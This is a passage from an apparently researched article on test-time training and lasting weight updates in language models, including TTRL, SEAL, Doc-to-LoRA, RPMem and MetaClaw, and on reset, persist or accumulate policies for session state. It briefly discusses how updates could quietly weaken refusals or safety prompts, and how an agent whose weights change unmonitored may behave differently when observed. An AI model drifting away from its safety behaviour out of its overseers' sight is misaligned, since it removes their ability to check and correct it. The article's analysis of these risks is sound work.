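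The full-size version keeps attention over a sliding window of 8,000 tokens and takes one gradient step per 1,000 tokens. These steps change only the feedforward layers in the last quarter of the network's blocks. Updating the attention, normalisation or embedding layers as well made the outer loop unstable. Each of these blocks also has a second feedforward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pre-training. In a 24-layer model, updating one or three layers stored too little to keep up with full attention on longer texts, while updating 12 did about as well as updating six.

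Tandon and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models and compared them at context lengths of up to 128,000 tokens. TTT-E2E kept a small, steady advantage in loss over full attention as the context grew, while hybrids with Mamba2 or Gated DeltaNet layers fell behind. Most of the advantage came from early tokens, and it was present even before the first update. The suggested reason is that W₀ needs to suit only the next stretch of text, since the updates will supply new weights for later stretches. An evaluation with prompts and answers of a few hundred tokens would test only W₀, not the weights in use after a long document.

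TTT-E2E had much worse recall than a model with full attention. In three needle tests at 128,000 tokens, the full-attention model found 99%, 86% and 64% of the needles, and TTT-E2E found 6%, 5% and 3%. TTT-E2E's 8,000-token window covers about 6% of such a text, so it probably found little beyond the needles inside the window. A model with the same window and no updates did just as well. So once the user's correction about dates has left the window, the updated weights might preserve the general look of the conversation but not the rule.

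TTT-E2E read 128,000 tokens 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an H100, but it trains more slowly because training requires computing gradients of gradients. At 8,000 tokens, the length used for most of the models' training, it trained 3.4 times slower than full attention.

The weights reset to W₀ at the start of each new sequence. Updates continue while the model generates text, so it trains on its own output after every 1,000 tokens it writes.

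### Practising on one puzzle

The methods above train the model on text in the order it arrives. For a particular problem, the software can instead build a small training set and train the model on it before generating an answer.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, updated a model's weights at inference to solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). An ARC puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids, in which the second grid follows from the first by an unstated rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. To make training exercises from a puzzle, the researchers hid the second grid of one pair and had the model predict it from the other pairs. A puzzle with four pairs yields four exercises, and reordering the pairs and rotating, flipping or recolouring the grids yields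 many more. They trained a LoRA adapter on up to 250 exercises per puzzle, going through them twice in batches of two, which takes at most 250 gradient steps.

On the 400 public validation puzzles, accuracy rose from 18.3% to 47.1% with a model of 8 billion parameters. Part of this gain may come from voting, in which the model answers several rotated and flipped versions of each puzzle and the software picks the most common answers. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), which describes a similar system from the ARC competitions, reports the two effects separately. On ARC's private puzzles, voting multiplied accuracy by 2.6, and test-time training then roughly tripled it, so the training clearly accounts for much of the improvement. Larger reasoning models have since scored higher, and Akyürek and colleagues list OpenAI's o3 at 82.8%.

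Each puzzle gets its own adapter, which the software uses only for that puzzle. The underlying model doesn't change, so a mistake learned on one puzzle can't affect the next. In a test on 80 puzzles, a single shared adapter solved 24% fewer than separate adapters did.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks, the same method raised accuracy from 50.5% with ordinary in-context learning to 57.8%, and an adapter shared across tasks did even better. Akyürek and colleagues think this is because the tasks' distinct written instructions keep the model from confusing them, and because some tasks teach related skills. Sharing an adapter can therefore help or hurt, depending on how similar the tasks look. The gains were uneven, and accuracy at evaluating true-or-false expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

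### Rewarding the majority answer

Unlike ARC puzzles, most questions don't come with worked examples. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which needs only the questions. The model produces 64 answers to each question, and the software treats the most common answer as correct. The software gives matching answers a reward of 1 and all others a reward of 0, then updates the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely.

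Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on each benchmark, for 80 episodes on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition; 30 on AMC, another competition set; and 10 on the larger MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over these three benchmarks and GPQA, a set of science questions, rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its GPQA score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On MATH-500, it improved almost as much as a model trained on the same questions with the true answers.

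This works on AIME even though the majority answer was right only 37% of the time at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that most of the rewards were right anyway. Suppose 10 of the 64 answers agree on a wrong number, two are correct, and the other 52 are scattered across other wrong numbers. Those 52 correctly get a reward of 0, so 81% of the rewards are right even though the majority answer is wrong. On AIME, 92% of the rewards were right.

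In the example, only the 10 wrong answers receive a positive reward, so the update makes the model more confident in a mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains a larger share of the vote with each round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a majority can reflect a systematic bias, and *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the reward as reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. TTRL seems to reinforce the answers the model already favors, which helps on questions it usually gets right. Zuo and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. A smaller model gained 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 questions and 17 on the hardest.

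Training a model first on related problems with known answers can reduce the dependence on votes. *Learning on the Job* (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B before applying the majority-vote method, and the combination gave the paper's best results on every mathematics benchmark.

TTRL keeps its updates from one question to the next, so they accumulate over the whole benchmark. When Zuo and colleagues tested the updated models on other benchmarks, scores improved there too, which suggests that the models learned more than the answers to particular questions. Zuo and colleagues see TTRL as a step toward learning from a continuous stream of experience, which would require keeping the updates.

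### TTT-Discover: changing the weights to find one solution

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* uses reinforcement learning to train a model on a single problem, such as writing a faster program for a graphics chip. Its method, TTT-Discover, applies only where software can score an attempt, so it doesn't need a vote among the model's answers. In each of 50 steps, it samples 512 attempts from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and trains a LoRA adapter on the results. The full run of 25,600 attempts costs about $500.

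Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a researcher looking for a record needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

J = log E[exp(βR)]

where R is an attempt's score, E is the average over attempts, and β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. With β = 50, an attempt that scores 1.0 counts about 148 times as much as one that scores 0.9. The software adjusts β during the run, since a high value makes early training unstable. It also starts many attempts from good earlier solutions, and it penalises outputs that have become much more likely than they were under the original model. This penalty does a similar job to the pull-back term in dynamic evaluation, but it acts on the model's outputs instead of its weights.

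| Problem | Best earlier result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| Running time of a program on an A100 chip | 4,531 μs | 2,198 μs |
| Running time on an H100 chip | 1,371 μs | 1,161 μs |
| AtCoder programming contest, points | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

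The margins range from a halved running time to 65 points in a contest score of more than half a million. Earlier AI systems for this kind of search, such as AlphaEvolve, kept the model's weights frozen and put past attempts in its prompt.

A run returns the best solution it found, not the model. The solution is a piece of code or a mathematical object that people can check without knowing anything about the weights that produced it. The adapter has no further use, and it could even be bad at the problem on average, as long as it produced one record-setting solution. This makes the updated weights easier to discard than in the other methods in this section.

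### SEAL: updates that should last

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) works toward a model that takes in new information over time and keeps it. In its framework, SEAL, the model reads new material, such as a passage of text, and writes its own training data from it, which the paper calls a self-edit. Ordinary fine-tuning on the self-edit then changes the model's weights. An outer loop of reinforcement learning trains the model to write more useful self-edits by rewarding those that lead to better performance after fine-tuning.

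The paper's first experiments tested each self-edit in isolation, so they couldn't show whether later edits damage earlier ones. A further experiment applied a sequence of self-edits to the same model and retested it on the earlier tasks. Performance on those tasks gradually declined as edits accumulated. SEAL's training had not rewarded the model for keeping old knowledge, so this result is a baseline, not a limit of the approach. The ARC method avoids the problem by starting each puzzle from the same weights. Rannen-Triki and colleagues saw a similar problem when they carried updates from book to book.

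*STABLE* (2025) attributes the forgetting to the lack of any check on edits before they take effect. It adds a gate that tests each proposed edit for forgetting, then accepts the edit, scales it down or rejects it. The SEAL paper suggests having the model also write test questions about each passage while the passage is still in its context. These questions could later show whether the model has kept the knowledge, but a model that misread a passage would probably write the same error into both the training data and the test. Both kinds of check also detect only the losses they measure. A gate that measures only factual recall would accept an edit that preserved every fact but made the model less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

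## Turning context into weights

SEAL fine-tunes a model on a passage so that it can later answer questions without the passage in its context. The date correction could likewise move from the cache into the weights. Theoretical work shows how closely context can correspond to a change in weights, and several methods now convert context into such changes.

### Attention as a gradient step

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed that one attention layer can do the work of a training step. Suppose the context contains N examples of an unknown linear rule, each with an input x and an answer y. If we start with a weight matrix of zero and take one gradient step of size η on the average squared error, the prediction for a new input x is

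(η/N)(y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + …)

Apart from the factor η/N, this is attention without the softmax, with the inputs as keys, the answers as values and the new input as the query. For example, if the input (1, 0) has the answer 2, the input (0, 1) has the answer 3, and η = 2, both calculations predict 5 for (1, 1). Sun and colleagues' result on linear attention rests on the same algebra, but here the weights stay fixed and the attention layer gives the output a trained matrix would give.

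When von Oswald and colleagues trained single attention layers on random regression problems, most with ten examples each, the layers learned to make almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent. But these layers had no softmax and were trained only on regression. The researchers expect the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) dispute that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent carries over to language models trained on ordinary text. With token vectors the size of those in LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. A gradient step on a batch of examples also gives the same result in any order, whereas a language model's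 answers depend on the order of the examples in its prompt. This argument mainly counts against the batch version, because gradient descent on one example at a time does depend on order. In direct comparisons on LLaMA-7B, in-context learning and fine-tuning changed the output probabilities in different ways. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence is still an open hypothesis.

### Context as a rank-one change

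The result from Dherin and colleagues, mentioned earlier, avoids this dispute because it doesn't depend on what the model has learned. In a transformer block, attention passes its output to a feedforward network, which first multiplies it by a matrix W. Let a be the attention output for the current token without the context, and a′ the output with it. To get the same result without the context, we need a change M to the matrix such that

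(W + M)a = Wa′

or, equivalently, Ma = W(a′ − a). Many matrices satisfy this, and the smallest is

M = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

As long as a isn't zero, multiplying M by a gives W(a′ − a), as required, because aᵀa cancels ‖a‖². M is the outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one, and it has no effect on vectors perpendicular to a. It also has the form of a delta-rule write, in which a is the key and Wa′ is the new value.

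For a two-dimensional check, take W = [1, 2; 0, 1], and suppose the context changes the attention output from a = (1, 1) to a′ = (1, 3). Then W(a′ − a) = (4, 2), which gives

M = [2, 2; 1, 1]

W + M = [3, 4; 1, 2]

The changed matrix turns (1, 1) into (7, 3), and the original matrix turns (1, 3) into (7, 3) as well.

This M works only for this token. Suppose the same context changes another token's attention output from (2, 0) to (2, 1). The block should then compute W(2, 1) = (4, 1), but W + M maps (2, 0) to (6, 2). The second token needs its own change, [1, 0; 0.5, 0]. Each token the assistant writes therefore corresponds to a different change in every block. The hardware never computes these change matrices, so Dherin and colleagues call the weight change implicit.

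Real transformer blocks also add their input back to their output, so the full formula must also correct a bias vector. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression rather than language, replacing the context with the equivalent weight and bias changes gave the same outputs to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theory and again finds rank-one updates, but leaves studying models trained on language to future work.

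Because the formula holds for any prompt, and even for a network with random weights, it can't explain why a trained model learns from examples and an untrained one doesn't. Dherin and colleagues also describe the successive changes as a kind of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any series of additions to a matrix can be described that way.

They then tried to replace the separate changes with one fixed matrix, fitted to up to 100 queries about the same context. In a one-layer model, fitting to more queries brought the outputs without the context closer to the outputs with it, even for queries outside the fitted set. The practical methods also fit one lasting change to many queries.

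### Training a replacement for the prompt

Context distillation trains a model to respond without a prompt as it would have responded with it. It uses two copies of the same model. The teacher has the prompt c in its context and responds to a query x. The student sees only x, and gradient descent adjusts its weights θ′ to minimise

KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ′) )

Here θ is the teacher's fixed weights and y is the response. The KL divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, averaged over the teacher's responses. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

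Suppose c is the correction "the day comes first" and the assistant is about to start a date. With the correction in context, the teacher gives "04" a probability of 95% and "03" 5%. The student initially favors the American order and gives them 10% and 90%, so the divergence is about 2.0. If training raises the student's probability for "04" to 90%, the divergence falls to about 0.02.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) define internalising a context as training a student model on many different queries about it, usually generated by a language model, because a student trained on one query might learn only that one answer. They consider safety and alignment prompts prime candidates, because these prompts otherwise have to stay in the context throughout deployment.

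*Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) stores the new information in a small key-value cache instead of the model's own weights. The cache, called a Cartridge, is trained for a document with the same objective while the model stays frozen. It starts as the real cache for the first part of the document, and gradient descent then changes its keys and values directly.

The researchers first trained Cartridges only to predict the document's next token. The model could then reproduce the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but it answered other kinds of questions poorly. They got better results by having the model write questions about short pieces of the document, answer them with the piece in context, and act as the Cartridge's teacher. Averaged over their benchmarks, these Cartridges matched the quality of having the document in context while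 using 38.6 times less memory, and a server could generate up to 26.4 times as many tokens per second.

The main drawback is that a Cartridge must be trained in advance. Training one of this quality for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips, so the method makes sense only for a document that people will ask about many times.

Eyuboglu and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on the same kind of data, so we can compare the two places of storage fairly directly. On a translation task based on a grammar book, a Cartridge scored 4.5 points higher than an adapter of about the same size. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test unrelated to the documents, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3% as the adapters grew from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, but only from 54.7% to 54.3% with Cartridges of 0.15 to 0.96 gigabytes. The place of storage can therefore affect how much unrelated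 behaviour changes, even with the same source and objective.

### An adapter in one pass

Doc-to-LoRA, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, avoids a separate training run for each document. It uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs weights for another network. The frozen language model reads the document once, and the hypernetwork converts the activations at each layer into a rank-8 adapter for that layer's feedforward network. Adding the adapters to the model lets it answer questions about the document without rereading it.

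Charakorn and colleagues train only the hypernetwork H, on about 3.2 million contexts, to minimise

KL( p(y | x, c; θ) ‖ p(y | x; θ + H(c)) )

This is also context distillation, but it trains a general procedure for generating adapters instead of a single adapter. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) extends the idea with a hypernetwork that generates the adapters for all layers jointly.

The table compares the methods on 100 examples from SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, using a model with 2 billion parameters. A method scoring 100% would match the model's performance with the passage in context.

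| Method | Time per example | Relative score |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on 20 generated queries | 129 seconds | 50.6% |
| Distillation on 100 generated queries | 631 seconds | 65.0% |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.09 seconds | 86.6% |
| Distillation on the test question itself | 9 seconds | 98.8% |

The method in the last row is impractical because it requires knowing the question in advance, but its result shows that a rank-8 adapter can hold nearly everything needed for one answer. Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation to overtake Doc-to-LoRA with hundreds or thousands of queries, but to take much longer.

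Doc-to-LoRA was less faithful on long documents. Its training texts had at most 2,344 tokens, while some of the test documents had up to 32,000. Its relative score was 85.7% on one set of questions, but only 48.1% and 53.4% on two others. In another test, the hypernetwork took its activations from a model that could process images. The resulting adapters let a text-only model sort pictures into ten classes with 75% accuracy, so an adapter can also hold information that the model couldn't have received as ordinary text.

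Adapters can also interfere with unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues replaced each SQuAD passage with the sentence "You are a useful assistant," which should not affect the answers. The model scored 0.201 with this sentence in its context, but only 0.096 with an adapter made from it. They suspect that the hypernetwork has learned to generate adapters as if every question will be about the adapter's text, because all its training questions were. Ordinary distillation on the same sentence did not lower the score, which was 0.211.

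In *Doc-to-LoRA Analysis*, Derehag (2026) tested the released hypernetworks as a replacement for text memory. He works for Midbrain, a company whose product currently puts user memories in the context as text. On single passages, the model scored 0.882 with the text and 0.755 with the adapter, where 1 means that its answers matched the correct ones word for word. When the model could answer a question from the text but got it wrong with the adapter, 46% of its wrong answers were correct for a different question about the passage, which means the adapter had kept the information but linked it to the wrong question.

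The gap widened greatly with several documents. The model scored 0.870 with eight passages in context, only one of them relevant, but 0.198 with eight adapters added together. The relevant adapter alone reached 0.740. Attention can give an irrelevant passage little weight, whereas every adapter in the sum changes the calculation for every token. Scaling the adapters down raised the score only to 0.301.

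Derehag got a better result with real user memories when he combined each user's consolidated notes into one document before making the adapter. On a multiple-choice test of user preferences, accuracy was 39.1% with the adapter and 39.0% with the notes as text. This is only weak evidence that the adapter preserved the information in the notes, because past conversations stayed in the context as text in both cases, and accuracy with those alone was already 37.6%. When he made separate adapters and added them together, accuracy fell to 27.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

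### Similar outputs from different storage

These methods are imperfect, but they work well enough to show that where information is stored does not alone determine how it affects an output. The assistant could write the day first because of an adapter, a trained Cartridge or words in its cache. Evaluators who would test how a prompt affects a model's behaviour have the same reason to test an adapter made from that prompt. The interference results are a further reason to test the adapter on unrelated questions.

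Methods that produce similar outputs can retain information for different lengths of time. The implicit change disappears with the context, while an adapter made from the same words stays until somebody removes it. A Cartridge is a cache, but an operator can save it and reload it for months, which is one reason to consider classifying state by its lifetime.

Text memories and adapters also differ in how easily people can inspect them. Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RPMem*, which extends such adapters across sessions, note that text memories stay readable and separate from the model. An adapter is a set of matrices, which people can't easily read. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes a way to recover an adapter's contents by loading it and questioning the model with no document in the prompt, but the accuracy of the answers depends on the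 hypernetwork. If the adapter linked facts to the wrong questions, the answers would misrepresent its source.

If context distillation has changed the model's own weights, there is no separate adapter to remove, so the operator needs a copy of the old weights to undo the change.

An operator can read a safety prompt in the context and confirm that it is there. If the operator instead turns it into an adapter and adds that to other adapters, the prompt might lose much of its effect without any visible sign. Derehag tested only facts and preferences, so his results on eight passages don't show whether a safety instruction would fare as badly.

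## Reset, persist or accumulate: what happens when a session ends

When a session ends, the software that runs the model normally keeps an adapter and discards a TTT layer's updates, but it can discard, keep or continue changing either.

### Three operations on saved state

Let W₀ be the state a model has at release, and Wₙ its state at the end of session n. The operator can start the next session in one of three ways:

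- Reset: the session starts from W₀ again.
- Persist: this session and all later ones start from the same saved state, W\*. The software discards whatever they change.
- Accumulate: the session starts from Wₙ, so it builds on all the earlier ones.

Suppose our British user corrects the date format on Monday. On Tuesday, he writes to an American client and asks for the month first. On Wednesday, he asks for the date 4 March 2026 without specifying the order. If the state resets after each session, the assistant returns to its original month-first format and writes 03/04/2026. If the operator saved the state on Monday and reloads it each day, the assistant writes 04/03/2026, and Tuesday's request has no effect. If the state accumulates, the answer depends on how the update rule combined the two instructions.

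The operator also has to choose which sessions start from a given state. This scope can be one task, as with the adapters for ARC puzzles, one user, or all users. Monday's correction is useful in one user's sessions but would be a nuisance if it applied to everyone.

The policy has to cover every piece of writable state, and one system can treat different pieces differently. A chatbot with saved notes resets its cache but accumulates notes. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) carry over both an adapter and its optimiser's running totals from task to task. The term "test-time learning" does not specify the policy, since Niu and colleagues define it to include both persistent and "semi-persistent" changes.

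### One architecture under any policy

Gated DeltaNet's update rule contains nothing about sessions. The software normally sets the matrix S to zero before the first token, but it could instead load a saved S from disk.

Many conversations begin with the same text, such as a company's 5,000-token system prompt. A server can process that text once, save the resulting matrices, and load a copy of them at the start of each conversation. This saves computation and, apart from rounding, gives the same result as rereading the prompt. The saved matrices persist across sessions for everyone whose conversation begins with that prompt.

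A transformer's cache for a shared prefix serves the same purpose, but it is easier to reuse in part. If a second prompt shares only the first 3,000 tokens, the server can keep those entries and drop the rest. The server can't do this with S, which mixes all 5,000 tokens, so it needs another copy saved at token 3,000 or earlier. The copies are fairly small, and their size doesn't depend on the prompt's length. A model with 36 Gated DeltaNet layers, 32 heads per layer and 16,384 numbers per head would need about 38 megabytes per copy at two bytes per number. A hybrid also needs the saved cache of its attention layers.

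Whether S persists or accumulates can depend on when the software saves it. If the software saved S after a user's first message instead of just before it, and filed the copy under the shared prompt, every later conversation with that prompt would begin with that user's message already in memory. The mistake could be hard to spot because S doesn't list the tokens that went into it.

A model can run under any of these policies, but it won't necessarily work well. In the 2021 experiments with carried-over memory, the delta rule gave good predictions, but additive writing failed badly. A model that always started from W₀ in training also hasn't been trained to start from any other weights.

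### When resets help and when they hurt

The best evidence on resetting comes from image classifiers. In test-time adaptation, software keeps updating a trained classifier on a stream of unlabelled images, for example as fog or camera noise sets in. Without labels, many methods train the classifier to be more confident in its own predictions. This can reinforce mistakes, as in test-time reinforcement learning with majority votes. Over a long stream, the errors build up until the classifier assigns nearly every image to a few classes, a failure researchers call model collapse.

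*RDumb* (2023) proposed a deliberately simple remedy, restoring the original weights every 1,000 steps regardless of the model's state. This works because the underlying method, ETA, adapts quickly. It reached its best accuracy after about 200 steps, or 12,500 images, which left most of each interval for using what it had learned.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compares several policies on a benchmark of photographs in which one kind of corruption gradually gives way to another. The table shows the share of images classified correctly under each policy at three levels of difficulty.

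| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights, no updates | 33.9% | 16.9% | 1.3% |
| ETA without resets | 43.2% | 19.0% | 0.3% |
| ETA with RDumb's resets | 49.5% | 39.4% | 9.8% |
| ETA with Lim and colleagues' resets | 51.2% | 41.9% | 17.1% |

At the hard level, a model that accumulated its updates did worse than one that never learned. A model that learned with occasional resets did better than both at every level.

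Individual resets can still lower accuracy. Lim and colleagues compared accuracy over the ten batches before and after each of RDumb's resets, apparently at the hard level. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.55 points, while the helpful ones raised it by an average of 4.32 points. After a drop, the model took an average of 214 batches to recover, about a fifth of the time between resets. Based on these figures, the average reset immediately lowered accuracy by about 2 points, even though the policy as a whole raised it from 0.3% to 9.8%. Most of the benefit must therefore come from preventing later collapses.

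*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also reports large drops after RDumb's resets and questions whether one reset interval suits every case. Both papers promote competing methods, but they report the same problem.

Lim and colleagues' method resets only when the model seems close to collapse. It averages the model's scores over a batch of images, converts them to probabilities p, and computes how concentrated these are:

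C = p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …

With four classes, C is −1.39 if the average prediction is spread evenly, and about −0.59 if one class gets 85% and the others 5% each. The software resets the model when C rises above its running average. After a reset, this average starts high again, which gives the model time to adapt before it can be reset again.

The reset is also partial. It restores a share r of the layers:

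r = r₀ + λ(C − average C)

The software resets layers starting from the output end, because damage from wrong labels appears there first. For example, if the running average is −1.0, r₀ is 0.1, λ is 1 and C is −0.59, then r is 0.51. In a network with 15 layers, the last eight therefore return to their original weights, while the first seven keep their adapted weights.

About 38% of these resets were still harmful, but the average loss was only 2.50 points, and the model recovered within 32 batches. Both parts of the method matter. With ROID, a stronger base method, accuracy at the hard level was 21.4%. It fell to 17.2% with resets at a fixed interval and to 16.0% when each reset restored all the layers.

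Resetting on a fixed schedule is particularly risky when the input changes at unpredictable times, as the subject of a conversation does. In one hard test with regular changes, RDumb's resets raised ROID's accuracy by 46% in relative terms. When Lim and colleagues randomised how long each corruption lasted, the resets lowered it by 3%.

Some researchers prefer to avoid resets. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) introduced PeTTA and reported that it beat RDumb on every dataset and at every reset frequency. However, that comparison applied RDumb's resets to a different base method, RoTTA, which scored under 3% at every level in Lim and colleagues' tests. In the same tests, PeTTA averaged 21.8%, compared with 32.9% for ETA with RDumb's resets.

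Partial resets have two safety drawbacks. They leave a mixture of original and adapted layers that no evaluator has tested. Lim and colleagues' software also keeps a long-running average of earlier adapted weights, and after a reset it pulls the most important weights back toward that average. This improves accuracy, but it can also bring back something the model learned before the reset.

*Info3R* (Baek, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses another trigger to reset the memory of a model that builds a 3D scene from video. This memory is a set of vectors rather than weights. Each frame moves the vectors a fraction α of the way toward new values, and α is small if the frame nearly repeats the last one or contains little detail. After each frame, the software adds α divided by the model's confidence to a running total and resets the memory once the total passes a threshold. For example, with a threshold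 of 10 and α = 0.2, a confidence of 2 leads to a reset after about 100 frames, and a confidence of 0.5 after about 25.

At a reset, Info3R rebuilds its memory from the current frame but keeps its record of where the camera has moved, so it can fit new frames into the existing map. On long driving videos, its average camera-tracking error was 30.5, compared with 51.2 for LongStream, which refreshes periodically. The systems also differ in other ways, so what triggers a reset may explain only part of the difference in error. An assistant could similarly clear its fast weights at the end of a session and keep one readable note about dates.

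It is less clear that the triggers would work for language models. A classifier near collapse keeps repeating a few answers, but a language model that had become less likely to refuse dangerous requests could still write varied, confident text, so a trigger like Lim and colleagues' might never fire. A trigger like Info3R's would fire eventually, because its running total grows with every update, but the model's confidence would delay the reset.

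### Accumulating memory across sessions

RPMem, the system from Zhao and colleagues mentioned earlier, is a clear example of accumulation for one user. It updates the user's memory after each session in two steps, and a third step makes the memory usable:

1. A frozen encoder reads the session, and a trained network compresses the result into an array q of fixed size, however long the session was.
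2. A gate combines q with the existing memory h.
3. A decoder turns the new h into a LoRA adapter for the language model.

The gate's formula is

hₜ = z hₜ₋₁ + (1 − z) qₜ

where z is between 0 and 1, and the gate computes a separate z for each entry from the old memory and the new session. If z is 0.9 every time, a session keeps 35% of its original weight after ten more sessions and about 0.2% after 60. If z is 0.99, it still has 55% after 60. Each entry of h is a weighted average of what the sessions wrote there, so it can't grow beyond the largest of those values. As with forgetting gates, this limits the memory and not the behaviour.

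Zhao and colleagues first train the compressing network and the decoder by context distillation, then train the gate on questions from the intended application. On PERMA, a test of user preferences that emerge and change over many sessions, Qwen3-8B answered 85.52% of questions correctly with RPMem and 72.5% with the full history in its context. Part of this lead may come from training the gate on other users' PERMA histories. On a different benchmark, RPMem scored 38.1% with a gate trained on PERMA and 45.7% with a gate trained on that benchmark.

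The learned gate was essential. Using only the latest session's memory gave 53.6%, averaging the adapters gave 54.2%, and keeping every session's adapter side by side gave 13.8%. The last result fits Derehag's finding that summed adapters interfere with one another. The gate also learned to write sessions that open a new topic more strongly than sessions that add to a familiar one. After 60 updates, 6.6 times as much remained of the new-topic sessions as of the familiar-topic ones. A small correction on a familiar subject could therefore fade much sooner than a user expects.

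An update takes 0.043 seconds, and the memory stays at about 37 megabytes per user over 64 sessions. Using the memory slightly reduces general ability. Accuracy fell by 1.8 points on MMLU and 1.4 on GSM8K, but by 3.8 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. An adapter made from only the latest session lost slightly more on all three, so the drop seems to come from using an adapter at all rather than from accumulating sessions.

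RPMem's memory also survives when the language model is replaced. The array h doesn't depend on the model that answers questions, so a developer who switches to a new model needs to train only a new decoder. In one set of PERMA histories, Zhao and colleagues switched models partway through and went on updating the same memory. Accuracy was 85.4% when they moved from a 4-billion-parameter model to an 8-billion-parameter one, and 76.0% in the other direction. This is convenient for users, but installing a new model doesn't reset the memory. Something a user typed under the old model can still affect the new one's answers, and evaluators who test the new model with an empty memory won't detect this.

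### Training while the user is away

*MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) accumulates both text and weights, at different speeds. After an agent fails at some tasks, a separate language model uses the failures to write short rules, such as checking a file path before reading the file. These rules are available to the agent's prompt immediately. The software also trains a LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning, which takes longer, and loading the new weights briefly interrupts the agent. It therefore trains only when the user seems to be away, based on set sleeping hours, 30 minutes without keyboard or mouse activity, or a meeting in the user's Google Calendar.

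Changing the written rules can make earlier attempts misleading as training data for the weights. Suppose the agent gets a date wrong, and the software adds a rule that prevents the error. Training on the old failure would then penalise the model for a mistake that the rule already prevents. The software therefore labels each attempt with the version of the rule library, and when the library changes, it deletes the attempts made under older versions.

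According to The Decoder's *MetaClaw framework trains AI agents while you're in meetings*, the full system raised the accuracy of Kimi-K2.5, an open model, from 21.4% to 40.6%, close to the 41.1% of GPT-5.2 without MetaClaw. The test simulated 44 workdays and involved no real users. In the 30-day part, every version's accuracy dropped sharply after day 25. Xia and colleagues made the tasks harder toward the end, so the drop isn't evidence that errors accumulated, but it makes them difficult to rule out.

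The rule library has no step for removing rules, so a bad rule stays unless a person deletes it, and the adapter keeps training on attempts made with that rule in place. The weights also change when nobody is monitoring the agent, so it may behave differently when a user returns from a meeting.

### Errors and leakage

The table compares the policies for a single piece of state.

| Policy | Usefulness | Build-up of errors | Leakage between users |
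|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | Users must repeat their corrections | An error ends with the session | None through this state, if the reset is complete |
| Persist | Keeps chosen lessons, which can go out of date | A saved error returns in every session but doesn't grow | Possible if one user's material is in a copy that others load |
| Accumulate | Can improve with experience | Later updates can build on earlier errors | Possible whenever users share the state |

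Accumulation is much riskier when more users share the same memory. Suppose one session in 10,000 leaves a harmful change that later sessions don't remove. A user with a private memory has about a 1% chance of being affected over 100 sessions. If all users share one memory, there is a more than 99.99% chance that it contains at least one such change after 100,000 sessions, and every user is then exposed to it. If the memory were reset after each session, about ten of those 100,000 sessions would still produce a harmful change, but none would affect later sessions.

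Giving each user a private memory doesn't remove the problem entirely. A lawyer's AI assistant could still carry details from one client's case into another's, because the same lawyer uses it for both. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often fast weights or accumulated adapters leak material in this way, and the work on RPMem and MetaClaw concentrates on accuracy.

### Whether deployed models need lasting updates

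If longer contexts could replace weights carried over between sessions, operators could avoid many of these risks by resetting the weights each time. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argues against this view in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, after presenting the case for it. In that case, models learn efficiently within a session and their contexts keep getting longer. A new employee may need six months to become productive, and perhaps a model could hold six months of work in its context.

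The length needed for that context depends on the format. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that a million tokens hold at most half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, and that eight months would take 10 billion tokens. If text and audio are enough, about 40 million tokens might cover several months.

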